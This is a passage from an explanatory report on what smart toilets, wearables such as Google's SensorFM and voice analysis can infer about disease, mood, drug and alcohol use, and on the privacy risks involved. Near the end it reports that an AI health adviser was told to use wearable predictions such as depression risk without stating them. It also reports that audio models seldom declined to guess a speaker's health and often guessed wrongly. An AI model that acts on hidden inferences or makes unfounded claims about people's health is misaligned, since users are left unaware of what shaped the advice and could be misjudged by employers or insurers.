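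Glenn and colleagues report a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 94% for urine, and 92% and 98% for stool. These figures need more caution because annotators decided what had happened by looking at the seat's own images, so a visit the camera failed to capture did not count as an error. The urine figures are also hard to reconcile with the number of visits, since only 15 of the 645 recorded visits had no urine. The reported positive predictive value of 97% would imply about 16 false detections, more than those 15 visits could produce, so the accuracy test presumably used a different set of images or visits.

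The test also checked only whether the seat can recognise urine and stool. Glenn and colleagues recommend further research on loose or bloody stool and cloudy urine, which are closer to what a doctor wants to know. Of 71 people who answered a survey, 69 said they would value alerts about their health, although the study had only 52 participants.

### What is on sale in 2026

| Device or method | What it records | Status |
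|---|---|---|
| Kohler Dekoda | Images of the bowl, for gut health, hydration and possible blood | Sold |
| Throne One | Images of stool, urine colour and bathroom habits | Sold |
| TOTO Stool Scan | Shape, hardness, colour and volume of stool | Sold in Japan, US launch planned for early 2027 |
| Withings U-Scan | Urine, with a device mounted in the toilet | Sold |
| TrueLoo | Images of urine and stool | In commercial use in care homes |
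| Stanford toilet | Ten urine markers, urine flow, stool form, two prints | Prototype |
| Stool sampling in the waste pipe | Stool samples for chemical analysis | Feasibility shown |
| Drug testing in a home toilet | Drug metabolites in urine | Feasible, absent from the products above |

Kohler markets Dekoda, a health tracker that clips onto the toilet bowl, through a spin-off called Kohler Health (Aouf, 2026, *Kohler's gut-health tracker clips onto the toilet bowl*). According to Edwards (2026, *This latest health tracker clips to your toilet, guess why*), it tracks gut health, hydration and "potential signs of blood". Kohler describes the data as end-to-end encrypted, but critics dispute that description. Dekoda costs $449 plus $130 a year for a family, and Throne One costs $399 plus $70 a year, according to a summary of a WIRED article by Galvin (2026, *Smart Toilets Are Already Using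 AI to Analyze Your Poop*). Galvin found that gastroenterologists doubted such products are worth the price yet.

The makers present these devices as aids to managing health and do not claim that the devices diagnose disease. TOTO says its product tracks trends in bowel habits and draws no major diagnostic conclusions. A toilet that diagnosed colon cancer would need approval from a regulator such as the FDA. These details come from an August 2026 Business Insider article, which 中财网's *AI开始盯上你的马桶了* (2026) summarises in Chinese.

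The same article quotes two gastroenterologists who see a use for the record. Kyle Staller of Massachusetts General Hospital considers it more objective than a patient's memory and potentially helpful for people with constipation or irritable bowel syndrome. Brennan Spiegel of Cedars-Sinai would consult it when adjusting medicines. Neither use requires the device to find a new disease. Staller warns that for everyone else, constant tracking may draw attention to normal changes. Stress, travel, food and medicines affect digestion, and nobody has properly validated a way to tell these changes from early signs of disease.

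Blood is the most serious sign these cameras are used to detect, and one of the hardest to judge from a picture. Bowel cancers can bleed in amounts too small to see, which is why screening programmes test stool chemically. The Hospitalist reported that an earlier image model, tested on 3,328 pictures, was 76% accurate at detecting visible blood. That figure means little without knowing what share of the pictures contained blood. If 76% had none, a model that always output "no blood" would have been just as accurate.

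Throne plans a future product that it hopes will find hidden blood by photographing stool at several wavelengths of light. Another approach is to collect a sample. *A hands-free stool sampling system for monitoring intestinal health and disease* describes equipment that separates stool from water in the waste pipe and washes off a small amount for chemical analysis. The paper argues that imaging toilets have not matched the diagnostic specificity of such tests. The system would work out of sight after an ordinary flush, making it convenient for patients and nearly impossible for a guest to notice.

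### Drug use

Urine drug tests mostly detect metabolites, the substances the body converts drugs into. For example, the body turns much of a dose of cocaine into benzoylecgonine, which remains detectable in urine for days. A common type of test strip contains coloured antibodies and a printed line of the substance they bind to. If the urine contains enough of the metabolite, the metabolite binds to the antibodies before they reach the line, and the line doesn't appear. A camera could detect a missing line as easily as it could read a coloured pad.

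Laboratories confirm positive strip results with a more precise method, because some ordinary medicines can also bind to the antibodies. Even a confirmed result shows only that the drug was in the body in recent days, or recent weeks for heavy cannabis users. It does not show whether the person was impaired or had a prescription. US courts treat a urine test ordered by the government as a search because urine can reveal so much.

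Stanford's licensing page for its smart toilet, *A Fully-Automated Smart Toilet Mount for Continuous Human Health Monitoring*, lists "monitor drug use" among the applications and includes the military and the workplace among the settings. Its table of current and potential uses includes 14 drug tests, including tests for cocaine, cannabis and several opioids. However, the published prototype used a general urinalysis strip, which does not detect drugs. The reported functions of Dekoda, Throne One, Stool Scan and U-Scan do not include drug testing either.

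Adding a drug test to a toilet that already handles strips would mainly mean changing the strip. A software update could not add one to a toilet that only takes photographs, because metabolites at these concentrations do not show in a picture. Its maker could at most add a weak guess about opioid use based on constipation. Opioids often cause constipation, as Park and colleagues note, but so do many other things.

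A shared toilet would also be a poor place for a test with serious consequences. Inside Science's *Toilet Tracker Analyzes Your Outputs* (2020) reports that the Stanford unit was hard to sterilise after each use, which could cause false readings. In a drug test, residue from a previous user or a mistake about who was sitting there could incriminate the wrong person.

### Sewage from a single building

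Sewage can reveal drug use without any device in the bathroom. *Repurposing Sewage and Toilet Systems* (Yigci, Bonventre and colleagues, 2024) treats sewers and toilets together as sources of health data. A sampler in the pipe leaving a building collects a little water at intervals through the day, and a laboratory measures the drug metabolites in it. Analysts then use the total to estimate how much people took.

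Suppose a dormitory of 200 people produces 30,000 litres of wastewater a day, containing one microgram per litre of benzoylecgonine, a metabolite of cocaine. That is 30 milligrams a day. If 35% of a cocaine dose leaves the body in this form, the residents took roughly 90 milligrams of cocaine, or about one dose. Analysts prefer to measure metabolites rather than the drug itself because someone may have flushed unused cocaine down the toilet.

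The result covers the whole building, so it cannot show whether one person took ten doses or ten people took one each. It also includes visitors and, for drugs such as oxycodone, people with prescriptions. A prison gives clearer figures than a dormitory because its managers know how many people are inside and few outsiders use the toilets. The fewer people a pipe serves, the closer the result comes to a personal test, and for someone who lives alone the two are hardly different.

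Testing a building's sewage can also lead to testing the people in it. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in sewage from one dormitory, tested about 300 people who lived or worked there, and found two who were infected. A prison or university could do the same after finding drugs in a building's sewage.

### A study that would settle the accuracy question

To find out whether a toilet camera can detect bowel cancer, researchers could install the finished product in the homes of people waiting for a colonoscopy. The maker would have to stop changing its algorithm before the study began. Participants would use the toilet normally for several weeks and provide stool samples, which a laboratory would test for blood. All of them would then have the colonoscopy, whatever the toilet had reported, because if only people with alerts had one, researchers would not learn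 how many cancers the camera had missed. The doctors performing the colonoscopies would not know the device's results. If 4% of participants had cancer, a study of 2,500 people would include 100 cases, enough to estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within eight percentage points.

Researchers also need a second group, of healthy people using ordinary shared bathrooms, to measure false alarms, which accumulate because the device repeats its test every day. Suppose no more than 10% of healthy users should get a false alarm within a year. With one bowel movement a day and independent errors, the device could raise a false alarm on no more than about one visit in 3,500. To show that it meets this standard, researchers would need about 10,500 visits without a false alarm, for instance from 350 people over 30 days. The visits should include days when someone has eaten beetroot, is menstruating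 or has just cleaned the toilet, since each can change the colour of the water.

Researchers could also test identification properly in the same households. They would register the residents in the first month and test the system several months later, with guests also using the toilet. They would report how often the system assigned a visit to the wrong resident and how often it mistook a guest for a resident.

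## What wearables can tell about disease, mood and drug use

A watch or smart ring measures physical signals through the skin, and models infer illness from how those signals change over days and weeks. These devices can't test for blood or protein in urine, as a chemical strip in a toilet can, so their evidence is less specific. But it covers far more people, because manufacturers already hold recordings from millions of wearers.

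### What the sensors pick up

The Google devices that Narayanswamy and colleagues studied have up to five relevant sensors. An optical sensor measures pulse and estimates blood oxygen, an accelerometer records movement, and an altimeter detects climbing. Two more sensors measure skin temperature and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. To save battery and storage, each device keeps 34 summary values a minute and discards the raw signals. Some of these values are inferences, such as sleep stage, which the device estimates from movement and pulse.

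Illness can change several of these signals at once. A fever raises skin temperature and pulse, a leg injury changes how someone walks, and depression often disturbs sleep and reduces activity. Medicines can affect the signals too. Beta-blockers, for example, slow the heart all day.

One of the most useful signals is heart rate variability, the small differences in time between one heartbeat and the next. A common measure is the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD):

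RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between successive intervals)

Suppose four intervals between heartbeats last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds. They average 820, a pulse of about 73 beats a minute, and their RMSSD, a measure of how much successive intervals differ, is about 54 milliseconds. Intervals of 810, 820, 830 and 820 give the same pulse but an RMSSD of only 10. The intervals usually vary more in a healthy heart at rest, because the nerves that slow it act more strongly as the person breathes out. Exertion, stress, infection, poor sleep, ageing and stimulant drugs can all reduce the variation, so a low value is a sign that something is affecting the heart but isn't enough to identify the cause. Researchers try to narrow down the cause with models that combine many signals over a long period.

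### Google's SensorFM

SensorFM is the largest attempt so far. Google trained it on ten weeks of data from each of five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users in more than 100 countries, collected between September 2024 and September 2025. Google also gives the dataset's size as over two billion hours and as over a trillion minutes, but two billion hours is only 120 billion minutes, so the number of people is the safer measure.

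The model processes one day of data at a time and learns by reconstructing hidden 20-minute pieces of each signal. Sometimes the training software hides 80% of the pieces at random. At other times it hides a long block of time, as if the wearer had taken off the watch, or half of the signals, as if some sensors had switched off.

Real recordings already have many gaps. Liu and McDuff (2026), in *SensorFM*, explain that older methods either filled them with estimates, which can bias a model, or threw away incomplete days. SensorFM treats a real gap like a piece that the software has hidden, but training counts errors only where the watch recorded a value:

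training error = average of (reconstructed value − recorded value)², over hidden values that the watch had recorded

In one test, Narayanswamy and colleagues deleted an hour of data from each day. The average daily step count fell from 6,227 to 5,959, and the model's reconstruction brought it back to 6,208. Gaps in the record, which Gambhir saw as a weakness of wearables, are therefore less of an obstacle than they were. But an average can hide large errors on individual days, so the test does not show that the model can recover what a particular person did with the watch off.

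The team then tested the model on 35 tasks, using data from 13,985 American adults in three studies. One study included blood tests, another sleep tracking, and the third questions about mental health. For each task, the team combined each person's daily embeddings, compressed the result to 50 numbers and trained a linear prediction head, which it tested on people left out of training.

There were two main comparisons. One used engineered features, 680 daily statistics that researchers had designed by hand, such as the average pulse and the strength of its daily rhythm. SensorFM did better on 34 of the 35 tasks. The other used only age, sex, body mass index and race. SensorFM beat these demographic facts on 24 of 30 tasks by the paper's count, although its table lists 31. The AUCs for some of the yes-or-no tasks were:

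| What the head predicts | Source of the label | Demographics only | Engineered features | SensorFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currently working | Self-report | 0.637 | 0.769 | 0.912 |
| Smoking | Self-report | 0.629 | 0.754 | 0.870 |
| Taking medicine for depression or anxiety | Self-report | 0.594 | 0.773 | 0.819 |
| Having Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes | Self-report | 0.589 | 0.726 | 0.814 |
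| Hypertension | Self-report | 0.762 | 0.747 | 0.786 |
| Diabetes | Self-report | 0.688 | 0.727 | 0.763 |
| Insulin resistance | Blood test | 0.717 | 0.710 | 0.761 |
| Disability | Self-report | 0.600 | 0.702 | 0.753 |
| Depression | Questionnaire score | 0.653 | 0.682 | 0.726 |
| Cardiovascular disease | Self-report | 0.701 | 0.696 | 0.712 |
| Pre-diabetes | Blood test | 0.731 | 0.728 | 0.704 |
| Anxiety | Questionnaire score | 0.641 | 0.654 | 0.698 |

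The highest scores are for facts about how people live. When someone gets up and moves around on weekdays probably reveals whether they have a job. SensorFM predicted cardiovascular disease barely better than demographics did, and only about 35 of the 1,524 people in that test had a diagnosis, so the difference could easily be chance. A company that already knows a customer's age and weight would learn little more about heart disease from these embeddings, but much more about whether the customer has a job, smokes or receives Medicaid.

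The AUC for depression, 0.726, is too low for a diagnosis. If the scores of people with and without depression follow bell curves of equal width, this AUC allows a sensitivity and specificity of about 66% each. In the study, 29% of participants scored above the questionnaire's threshold. Among 1,000 people with the same proportion above the threshold, the head would correctly flag about 194 and wrongly flag about 237, a positive predictive value of 45%.

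Many of the labels are also weak, because most diagnoses were self-reported and someone with undiagnosed diabetes would count as healthy. A classifier trained on these labels finds people who resemble those with a diagnosis, and they may be similar partly because of treatment. SensorFM was better at identifying people who take medicine for depression or anxiety (0.819) than people with a diagnosis of either (0.717). Some antidepressants affect pulse and sleep, so the medicine may be easier to detect than the illness. To show that the model can find undiagnosed disease, researchers would have to test people who do not yet know whether they have it.

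Narayanswamy and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The model may not work on other brands of watch, and one-minute summaries lose detail that could matter for some conditions. About 79% of the people in the tests were white and 4% were Black. Each person had only one label per task, so the tests do not show whether the model can track changes in a person's health.

### Apple's model of weekly behaviour

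To test for changes over time, Apple trained a model on watch and phone data that about 162,000 participants in a heart study had agreed to share (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Sensor Data*). The model takes a week of hourly values for 27 quantities, including steps, walking speed, resting pulse and estimated fitness. Apple used contrastive training, treating two weeks from the same person as related recordings.

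The team tested the behavioural model on 57 tasks, alone and combined with an older Apple model of the raw pulse signal. For pregnancy, the behavioural model had an AUC of 0.864, the pulse model 0.873, and the two combined 0.921. Pregnancy changes both the circulation and the way people walk and exercise, so each model adds information the other lacks. For respiratory infection, the combined AUC was 0.763, compared with 0.632 for simple weekly averages plus age, sex and body mass index. The combined AUC for injury was 0.688. Adding the behavioural model did not improve predictions for diabetes, where the pulse model alone reached 0.829.

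Even pregnancy detection would produce many false alarms in general use. On the same bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.921 allows a sensitivity and specificity of about 84%. If 3% of wearers were pregnant, only about one in seven of those flagged would be. That rate is too low for a useful test, but an advertiser might accept it because showing an irrelevant advertisement to the other six costs little.

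Another 47 tasks involved inferring past illnesses and current medicines. The model that combined behavioural and pulse data was the best on 42 of them, usually by a small margin. Adding behavioural data to the pulse model raised the AUC for beta-blocker use by 0.055, one of the largest gains. Beta-blockers slow the heart, which the hourly behavioural data can show throughout the day, while the pulse sensor takes detailed recordings only a few times a day.

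The behavioural model identified a person's sex with an AUC of 0.999, but this overstates its ability because some of its inputs come from algorithms that already use the wearer's age and sex. Erturk and colleagues point out this leak and treat the task as a check on the model. They also warn that many health labels came from surveys and may be wrong, and that the model does not forecast illness.

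### Forecasts from a night in a sleep clinic

SleepFM forecasts disease, but its data did not come from consumer devices. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) trained it on overnight recordings of brain waves, eye movements, heart and muscle activity, and breathing from about 65,000 people, most of them patients at sleep clinics. Training moves each signal type's embedding closer to the average embedding of the other types from the same stretch of sleep, so the model has to represent how the brain, heart and lungs work together.

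The team linked the Stanford clinic's recordings to patients' medical records and tested its predictions of 1,041 conditions on 5,019 patients left out of training. The C-index was at least 0.75 for 130 conditions. Bai (2026), in an article for Stanford Medicine, lists values of 0.89 for Parkinson's disease, 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death and 0.81 for heart attack.

Some of this accuracy comes from easily available facts such as age and sex. A ranking that put older men first would do fairly well at predicting prostate cancer, for which SleepFM scored 0.89. For death, a model using only age, sex, body mass index and race scored 0.79, compared with SleepFM's 0.84. The sleep recordings raised the average AUC only from 0.73 to 0.76 for cancers, but from 0.62 to 0.72 for neurological conditions.

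Some forecasts may also have detected illness that had already begun. Thapa and colleagues counted a disease as new if its first diagnosis came more than seven days after the sleep study. Doctors often refer people to a sleep clinic because of symptoms, so a disease diagnosed a month later may already have been causing those symptoms. The team acknowledges that its patients do not represent the general population and that accuracy fell somewhat for patients from 2020 onwards.

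A watch can't simply make the same forecasts, because brain activity was the best signal for predicting neurological and mental disorders, and an ordinary watch does not record it. Bai mentions wearable data only as something the team might add later. To claim similar forecasts, a manufacturer would have to follow its own users for years and compare the predictions with their medical records.

### The falling cost of a new inference

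Building a new prediction head used to require a specialist to choose a method, write the code and adjust it by hand. Google gave this work to five AI agents running on Gemini language models. Each agent received a table of SensorFM embeddings with one column of labels. It then wrote a program to predict the labels and revised it based on its score, for up to 20 rounds. In some runs, an agent that had stopped improving could study the other agents' programs.

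The agents ran 30,516 experiments, or about 870 for each task. Their heads beat a plain linear head on 16 of 20 yes-or-no tasks and 12 of 15 numerical ones. Most of the gains were small. For smoking, the F1 score, which combines the share of smokers found with the share of flagged people who smoke, rose from 0.428 to 0.449. Many of the best programs did little more than compress the embeddings and fit a linear model. With so many attempts, some would score well by luck, so the team checked each winning program on people whose data the agents had not used. A company that skipped this check could overestimate how well its head works.

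The main saving is in labour. The programs ran on ordinary processors in an online notebook, and more capable language models tended to write better heads, so the work should need even less supervision as models improve. Collecting labels is still expensive, but pretrained models need fewer of them. SleepFM, using a tenth of its labelled patients, outperformed a demographic model that used five times as many.

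The cost of inferring personal traits has fallen most for those that have least to do with medicine, because people can be labeled for them with a simple question. Google paid for blood tests to label people for insulin resistance, but had to ask only one question to label them for smoking or employment. About 120 smokers among 1,500 people were enough to predict smoking with an AUC of 0.870. A manufacturer that already holds embeddings could ask about drinking, religion or debt in an app survey and have agents try to predict the answer for everyone else. No study here shows that religion or debt can be inferred this way, but finding out would now cost very little.

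Groups outside large companies can also build the underlying model. Apple has not released its behavioural model, citing the terms of participants' consent. But *Inertia-1* (Xu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) provides code for training models on movement data and compares ten training methods. It uses recordings from more than 115,000 people, mostly from large British and American health studies. Its models rely mainly on accelerometers and lack the pulse signal, so they cover less than SensorFM does.

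Inferences can also reach wearers without a formal alert. Google gave SensorFM's predictions to an AI health adviser, which wrote summaries for 31 real people. Google instructed the adviser to use predictions such as those about mood and heart risk, but never to state their exact values. Someone who asked how to improve their health could therefore receive advice based partly on a prediction of depression they had not asked for.

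Four doctors rated these summaries higher than ones written without the predictions. Their ratings did not differ significantly between summaries based on predictions and summaries based on real measurements. But the real measurements covered only metabolic health, so the study could not compare predicted depression with actual depression, and Liu and McDuff go too far in concluding that the predictions served the adviser about as well as the measurements. The doctors also showed no agreement on whether the advice was justified. In the example prompt that Google published, the predicted ten-year risk of heart disease is −3%, which is impossible.

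### Drugs and alcohol

The evidence that a watch can detect drug use is strongest for prescribed medicines. The AUC of 0.819 for depression and anxiety medicines came from about 8,000 people, far more than have taken part in studies of illegal drugs. A person who takes a tablet every day for years also gives a model many days of data, whereas one dose of cocaine may affect the pulse for only an hour or two.

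According to *Digital biomarker applications across the spectrum of opioid use disorder*, a 2023 review, people may forget or hide their drug use, and urine tests give little information about when it happened. A wrist sensor could show when someone used a drug, which would help a treatment programme learn what sets off drug use and offer support at that moment.

Cocaine raises the heart rate and reduces its variability. In *An Examination of the Feasibility of Detecting Cocaine Use Using Smartwatches*, Ertin, Sugavanam and colleagues (2021) looked for this pattern in daily life. They recruited adults in Baltimore who were already using cocaine and asked them to wear a chest band and a purpose-built sensor on each wrist for two weeks. After a server error destroyed some of the data, 14 participants remained. These participants logged 58 occasions of cocaine use on their phones and wore at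 least one wrist sensor during 34 of them.

Using the wrist signal, the algorithm detected 67% of events in women and 54% in men. It detected 86% in white participants (95% confidence interval 62% to 97%) and 45% in Black participants (26% to 65%). Darker skin absorbs more of an optical sensor's light, which may explain part of the gap, but there were only five white and nine Black participants, and a loose strap could also have contributed. Heart rates from the wrist and chest sensors matched closely in some participants and were almost unrelated in others. The wrist sensor also tended to read too low at high heart rates, when accuracy matters most for detecting cocaine use.

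The task was easier than it would be for an ordinary watch because Ertin and colleagues ran the algorithm on the three hours before and after each logged event, which narrowed the period it had to search. Almost 99% of participants' urine tests were positive for cocaine, leaving few drug-free days on which to count false alarms. Nearly all of the participants were also taking methadone, and most smoked.

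False alarms are a concern because exercise produces much the same pattern as cocaine. If an accelerometer shows that the wearer is sitting still, a fast pulse is unlikely to come from ongoing exercise, but it could still come from an argument, a fever, strong coffee, prescribed stimulants or a run that ended ten minutes earlier. If a detector checked every waking hour and was wrong 1% of the time, someone who never used cocaine would still get about five false alarms a month.

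Opioids pose a different difficulty because regular users develop tolerance. *The past, present and future of opioid withdrawal assessment*, a 2019 review, describes an early study in which four patients wore wristbands before, during and after taking cocaine or opioids. Skin conductance rose in people with low or moderate opioid use but changed little or not at all in heavy users. The signal may therefore be weakest in the people treatment programmes aim to reach. In *Impact of individual and treatment characteristics on wearable sensor-based digital biomarkers*, Chapman, Gullapalli and colleagues (2022) studied how such differences affect the signs of opioid use in adults receiving the drugs for acute pain.

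A larger study by Gullapalli, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Opioid misuse detection from cognitive and physiological data*, measured heart rate variability and breathing in 169 people with opioid prescriptions for chronic pain while they did computer tasks. One task tested how strongly pictures related to opioids held their attention. Based on a questionnaire, 116 of the 169 showed signs of misuse, so a model that flagged everyone would have been right 69% of the time. The method might help a doctor during an appointment, but it is not passive sensing and cannot run unnoticed on a watch, because the patient has to do the tasks.

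Alcohol is the one common drug that a wearable can measure chemically. A small amount leaves the body through the skin, and some US courts order people to wear ankle monitors that detect it in sweat. The reading lags behind blood alcohol, often by an hour or more, and hand sanitiser or perfume can distort it. An ordinary smartwatch has no such sensor, but it can record the higher pulse and lower heart rate variability that often follow an evening of drinking. A late meal, a hot bedroom or the start of a cold can have similar effects.

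None of SensorFM's 35 tasks concerned alcohol or illegal drugs. Its result for smoking suggests that a long-term habit may be easier to infer than a single occasion of use. Regular heavy drinking might therefore be easier to infer too, but researchers would first need to test a classifier for it on people whose drinking had been confirmed by blood or sweat measurements. Watch data from a single evening could at most give a reason to do a chemical test.

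## What a voice can tell about illness and intoxication

Unlike a watch, which only measures its wearer, a microphone picks up anyone who talks near it. Speaking is a demanding physical task that illness can disturb at several points. The lungs push out air, the vocal folds in the throat vibrate and turn it into sound, and the tongue, lips and jaw shape the sound into words. The brain chooses the words and times the movements.

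A disease may affect some of these steps and spare others. Parkinson's disease slows and stiffens muscles, which often makes the voice quiet, breathy and flat. Thies, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic speech analysis combined with machine learning reliably predicts the motor state*, recorded 78 people with Parkinson's on and off levodopa, the standard medicine. The drug improved breathing, voice and the planning of speech, but not articulation. For depression, *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* lists lower, less varied pitch, slower and sparser speech, and more use of "I" and of negative words.

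### How models analyse speech

Older systems rely on measures that researchers designed by hand. One of them is jitter, the unevenness of the vocal folds' vibration:

jitter = (average difference between successive vibration times) / (average vibration time)

Jitter measures how much the duration of vocal cord vibrations varies from one to the next. If four consecutive vibrations last 8.0, 8.2, 7.9 and 8.1 milliseconds, the average difference between neighbors is about 0.23 milliseconds, so the jitter is 2.9% of the average duration. A healthy voice holding a steady vowel usually stays near or below 1%. Shimmer is the equivalent measure for loudness, and other measures cover pauses, speed and pitch range.

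Newer systems use foundation models trained on raw audio. These models produce a list of numbers for each fraction of a second, and developers often average the lists into one embedding for the whole recording. Averaging blurs details that change from moment to moment, such as individual words, but keeps constant features such as the size of the speaker's throat, their accent, a lasting hoarseness, and the sound of the room and microphone.

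For this reason, one prediction head can use an embedding to recognise the speaker while another uses the same embedding to estimate their risk of Parkinson's. *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found speaker identity and gender in embeddings from general speech models. A company that stores embeddings to tell members of a household apart may therefore also hold information about their health, and how much depends on how the model was trained. Training a model only to recognise speakers should teach it to ignore a passing cold, but not a permanent tremor.

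Deleting the audio and keeping a transcript would not remove all of this information. Plantinga, Cordelle and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Language Matter for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech?* that models given only the text detected early Parkinson's as well as models given vocal features.

### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's is one of the illnesses most studied through voice, but most of the recordings come from set tasks in quiet rooms. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, for example, 203 people sat in a hospital room with a tablet 30 centimetres from their mouths, held an "ah" and read 20 sentences aloud. Under similar conditions, *Comparison of Speech Tasks in Human Expert and Machine Detection* (Plantinga, Sattari and colleagues, 2025) found that a system based on the speech recogniser Whisper did at least as well as clinicians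 who heard the same audio, though in practice clinicians also see their patients move. The system's advantage was clearest for younger patients, women and mild cases.

Some of the highest published figures were wrong. A 2023 study of held vowels reported an AUC of 0.97, but Iyer, Kemp and colleagues (2026) found an error in their software and lowered the figure to 0.83 in *Author Correction*. The review *Development of Neurodegenerative Disease Diagnosis and Monitoring from Traditional to Digital Biomarkers* had already cited the original result as a sign of very high diagnostic potential.

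Kopar and colleagues tested how changing conditions affects the detection of Parkinson's from speech, using recordings of 416 Spanish, German and Czech speakers, half of whom had the disease. When the same speakers repeated the task, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell by 1.9 percentage points on average. It fell by 12.5 points with new speakers and different recording conditions, and by 16.3 with a new language and dataset. The change in recording conditions reduced accuracy most for hand-made measures, by 32 points. Models trained on noisy recordings did better on clean ones than models trained on clean recordings did on noisy ones, which suggests that developers of a home system should train it on noisy recordings.

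Kopar and colleagues also applied the classifiers to a separate group of older Germans taking memory and language tests. Of 540 combinations of model, task and training data, only nine separated people with Parkinson's from healthy people moderately well. The best of these gave people with dementia similarly high scores for Parkinson's. These classifiers may detect abnormal speech in general, but the test group included only 18 people with Parkinson's, too few to rule out a more specific signal.

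The language problem looks easier to solve. *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) improved detection by shifting embeddings from one language towards those of another. *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection* (2026) instead removed the part of each embedding that predicts the language. This raised the average F1 score from 0.52 to 0.87 in languages absent from the training data. Neither method is designed to handle household noise or to distinguish Parkinson's from diseases that resemble it.

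*Remote AI Screening for Parkinson's Disease* (Islam, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has already worked in people's homes, though it is not passive because users must speak, smile and tap their fingers in front of a webcam. In the unsupervised home test, its sensitivity was 83% and its specificity about 78%. About three quarters of the people it flagged had Parkinson's, but nearly half of everyone in that test group had the disease. If 1% of users had it, only about one in 27 of those flagged would have it.

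### COVID-19 and the effect of recruitment

During the pandemic, many teams claimed to detect COVID-19 from a cough or a few spoken words. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 papers that supported the idea, 44 of which reported performance above 0.90. Their own study, part of the UK government's pandemic response, used recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, including 23,514 who had tested positive.

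The best model had an AUC of 0.846 on a random split of the participants, but a model could do well on this split just by detecting who sounded ill, whatever the cause. Many participants had taken a test because they felt ill, and most people who took one without symptoms were not infected. Infection and symptoms were therefore much more strongly correlated in the study (0.66) than they would be in a random sample of the public (0.15).

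This is confounding, in which a third factor linked to both the recording and the diagnosis produces some or all of the apparent accuracy. When Coppock and colleagues tried to remove it by matching infected and uninfected people on age, gender and reported symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.619. Exploratory checks suggested that unmeasured factors, such as background sound or unreported symptoms, accounted for part of the remaining accuracy.

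The team also simulated a more typical population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. Audio alone reached an AUC of 0.733, and a model using reported symptoms and demographic facts reached 0.757. Simply asking "do you have any symptoms?" would have given about 0.725:

AUC of a yes-or-no question = 0.5 + (0.65 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.725

Adding audio to the symptoms model raised its AUC only to 0.787, and the combination was not consistently more useful in practice.

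The recordings therefore added little to screening beyond what people could report about themselves. The 0.733 figure is more relevant to privacy, because a company with a microphone in the home could learn much of what a questionnaire would have told it without asking about symptoms. Matching removes that information because the person already knows it, but the company may not know it.

### Depression and alcohol

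Depression has no laboratory test, so researchers train voice models on questionnaires or clinicians' judgements, which makes it hard to show that a model is more accurate than either. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* used voice messages from Brazilians who described their past week or counted to ten. It reports accuracy comparable to that of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, but notes that the speakers were not very diverse and that there was little control over where they recorded. Slow, flat speech can come from tiredness or a sedative as well as from depression.

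Most earlier research consisted of small pilots under tightly controlled conditions, according to *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025). That study evaluated a model that analyzes both the words and the sound of speech in a large US health system. Some of the team worked for Ellipsis Health, a company that develops such technology. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) argues that accuracy is not enough for real-world use, and that it also matters how researchers prompt people to speak, how they define the condition, and whether the result holds on other datasets.

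Alcohol intoxication is easier to study because a breath test measures it objectively. *Survey on biomarkers in human vocalizations* (2024) describes a 2011 competition to tell drunk speakers from sober ones by a single utterance. The winning team scored 73%. If that figure were both the sensitivity and the specificity, and someone were drunk during 2% of their utterances at home, only about one alarm in 19 would be correct. Combining many utterances would help, but not if the model mistook something else for drunkenness. Sleepiness could cause this error, because the same survey reports that it also changes the voice, and people often drink late in the day, when they may be tired.

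A more recent experiment, *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026), looks for signs of drinking in drivers' speech. Participants spoke while sober and again about 30 minutes after drinking enough to reach a breath alcohol level of 0.08%, the usual US legal limit for driving. The paper presents the task as a way to estimate impairment, not as a definitive test of intoxication. The sober recording always came first, so fatigue or familiarity with the task could explain part of any difference between the recordings.

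### General audio models

All of these systems need developers to train a model or a prediction head for a particular condition. With an audio-language model, which accepts recordings as well as text, anyone can ask whether a speaker sounds ill. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with such questions, using 22,064 clips and covering eight personal traits. The nine open-source models identified gender correctly 93% of the time on average. The health clips were coughs, sighs, laughs and similar sounds, and no model was right about health more than 49.6% of the time.

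*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used part of the same collection to test eight model variants, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio. The models refused to guess a person's health in 0% to 10.6% of cases, and their guesses were right 42% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models' health claims were therefore unfounded and did not reveal private facts, but they could still harm someone if an employer or insurer believed them.

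Despite those results, such models may be able to detect illness in conversation. Qwen2-Audio, one of the 13 models, did no better than chance on coughs and sighs, but *Zero-Shot Cognitive Impairment Detection from Speech Using AudioLLM* (2025) found that it could detect cognitive impairment from speech about as well as models trained for the task.

Some inferences about social traits were better than chance. In VoxSafeBench, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified which of three income groups a speaker belonged to 51.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. But many of the HearSay clips come from public lectures, so the quality of the room and microphone may have given the model a clue that a home recording would lack.

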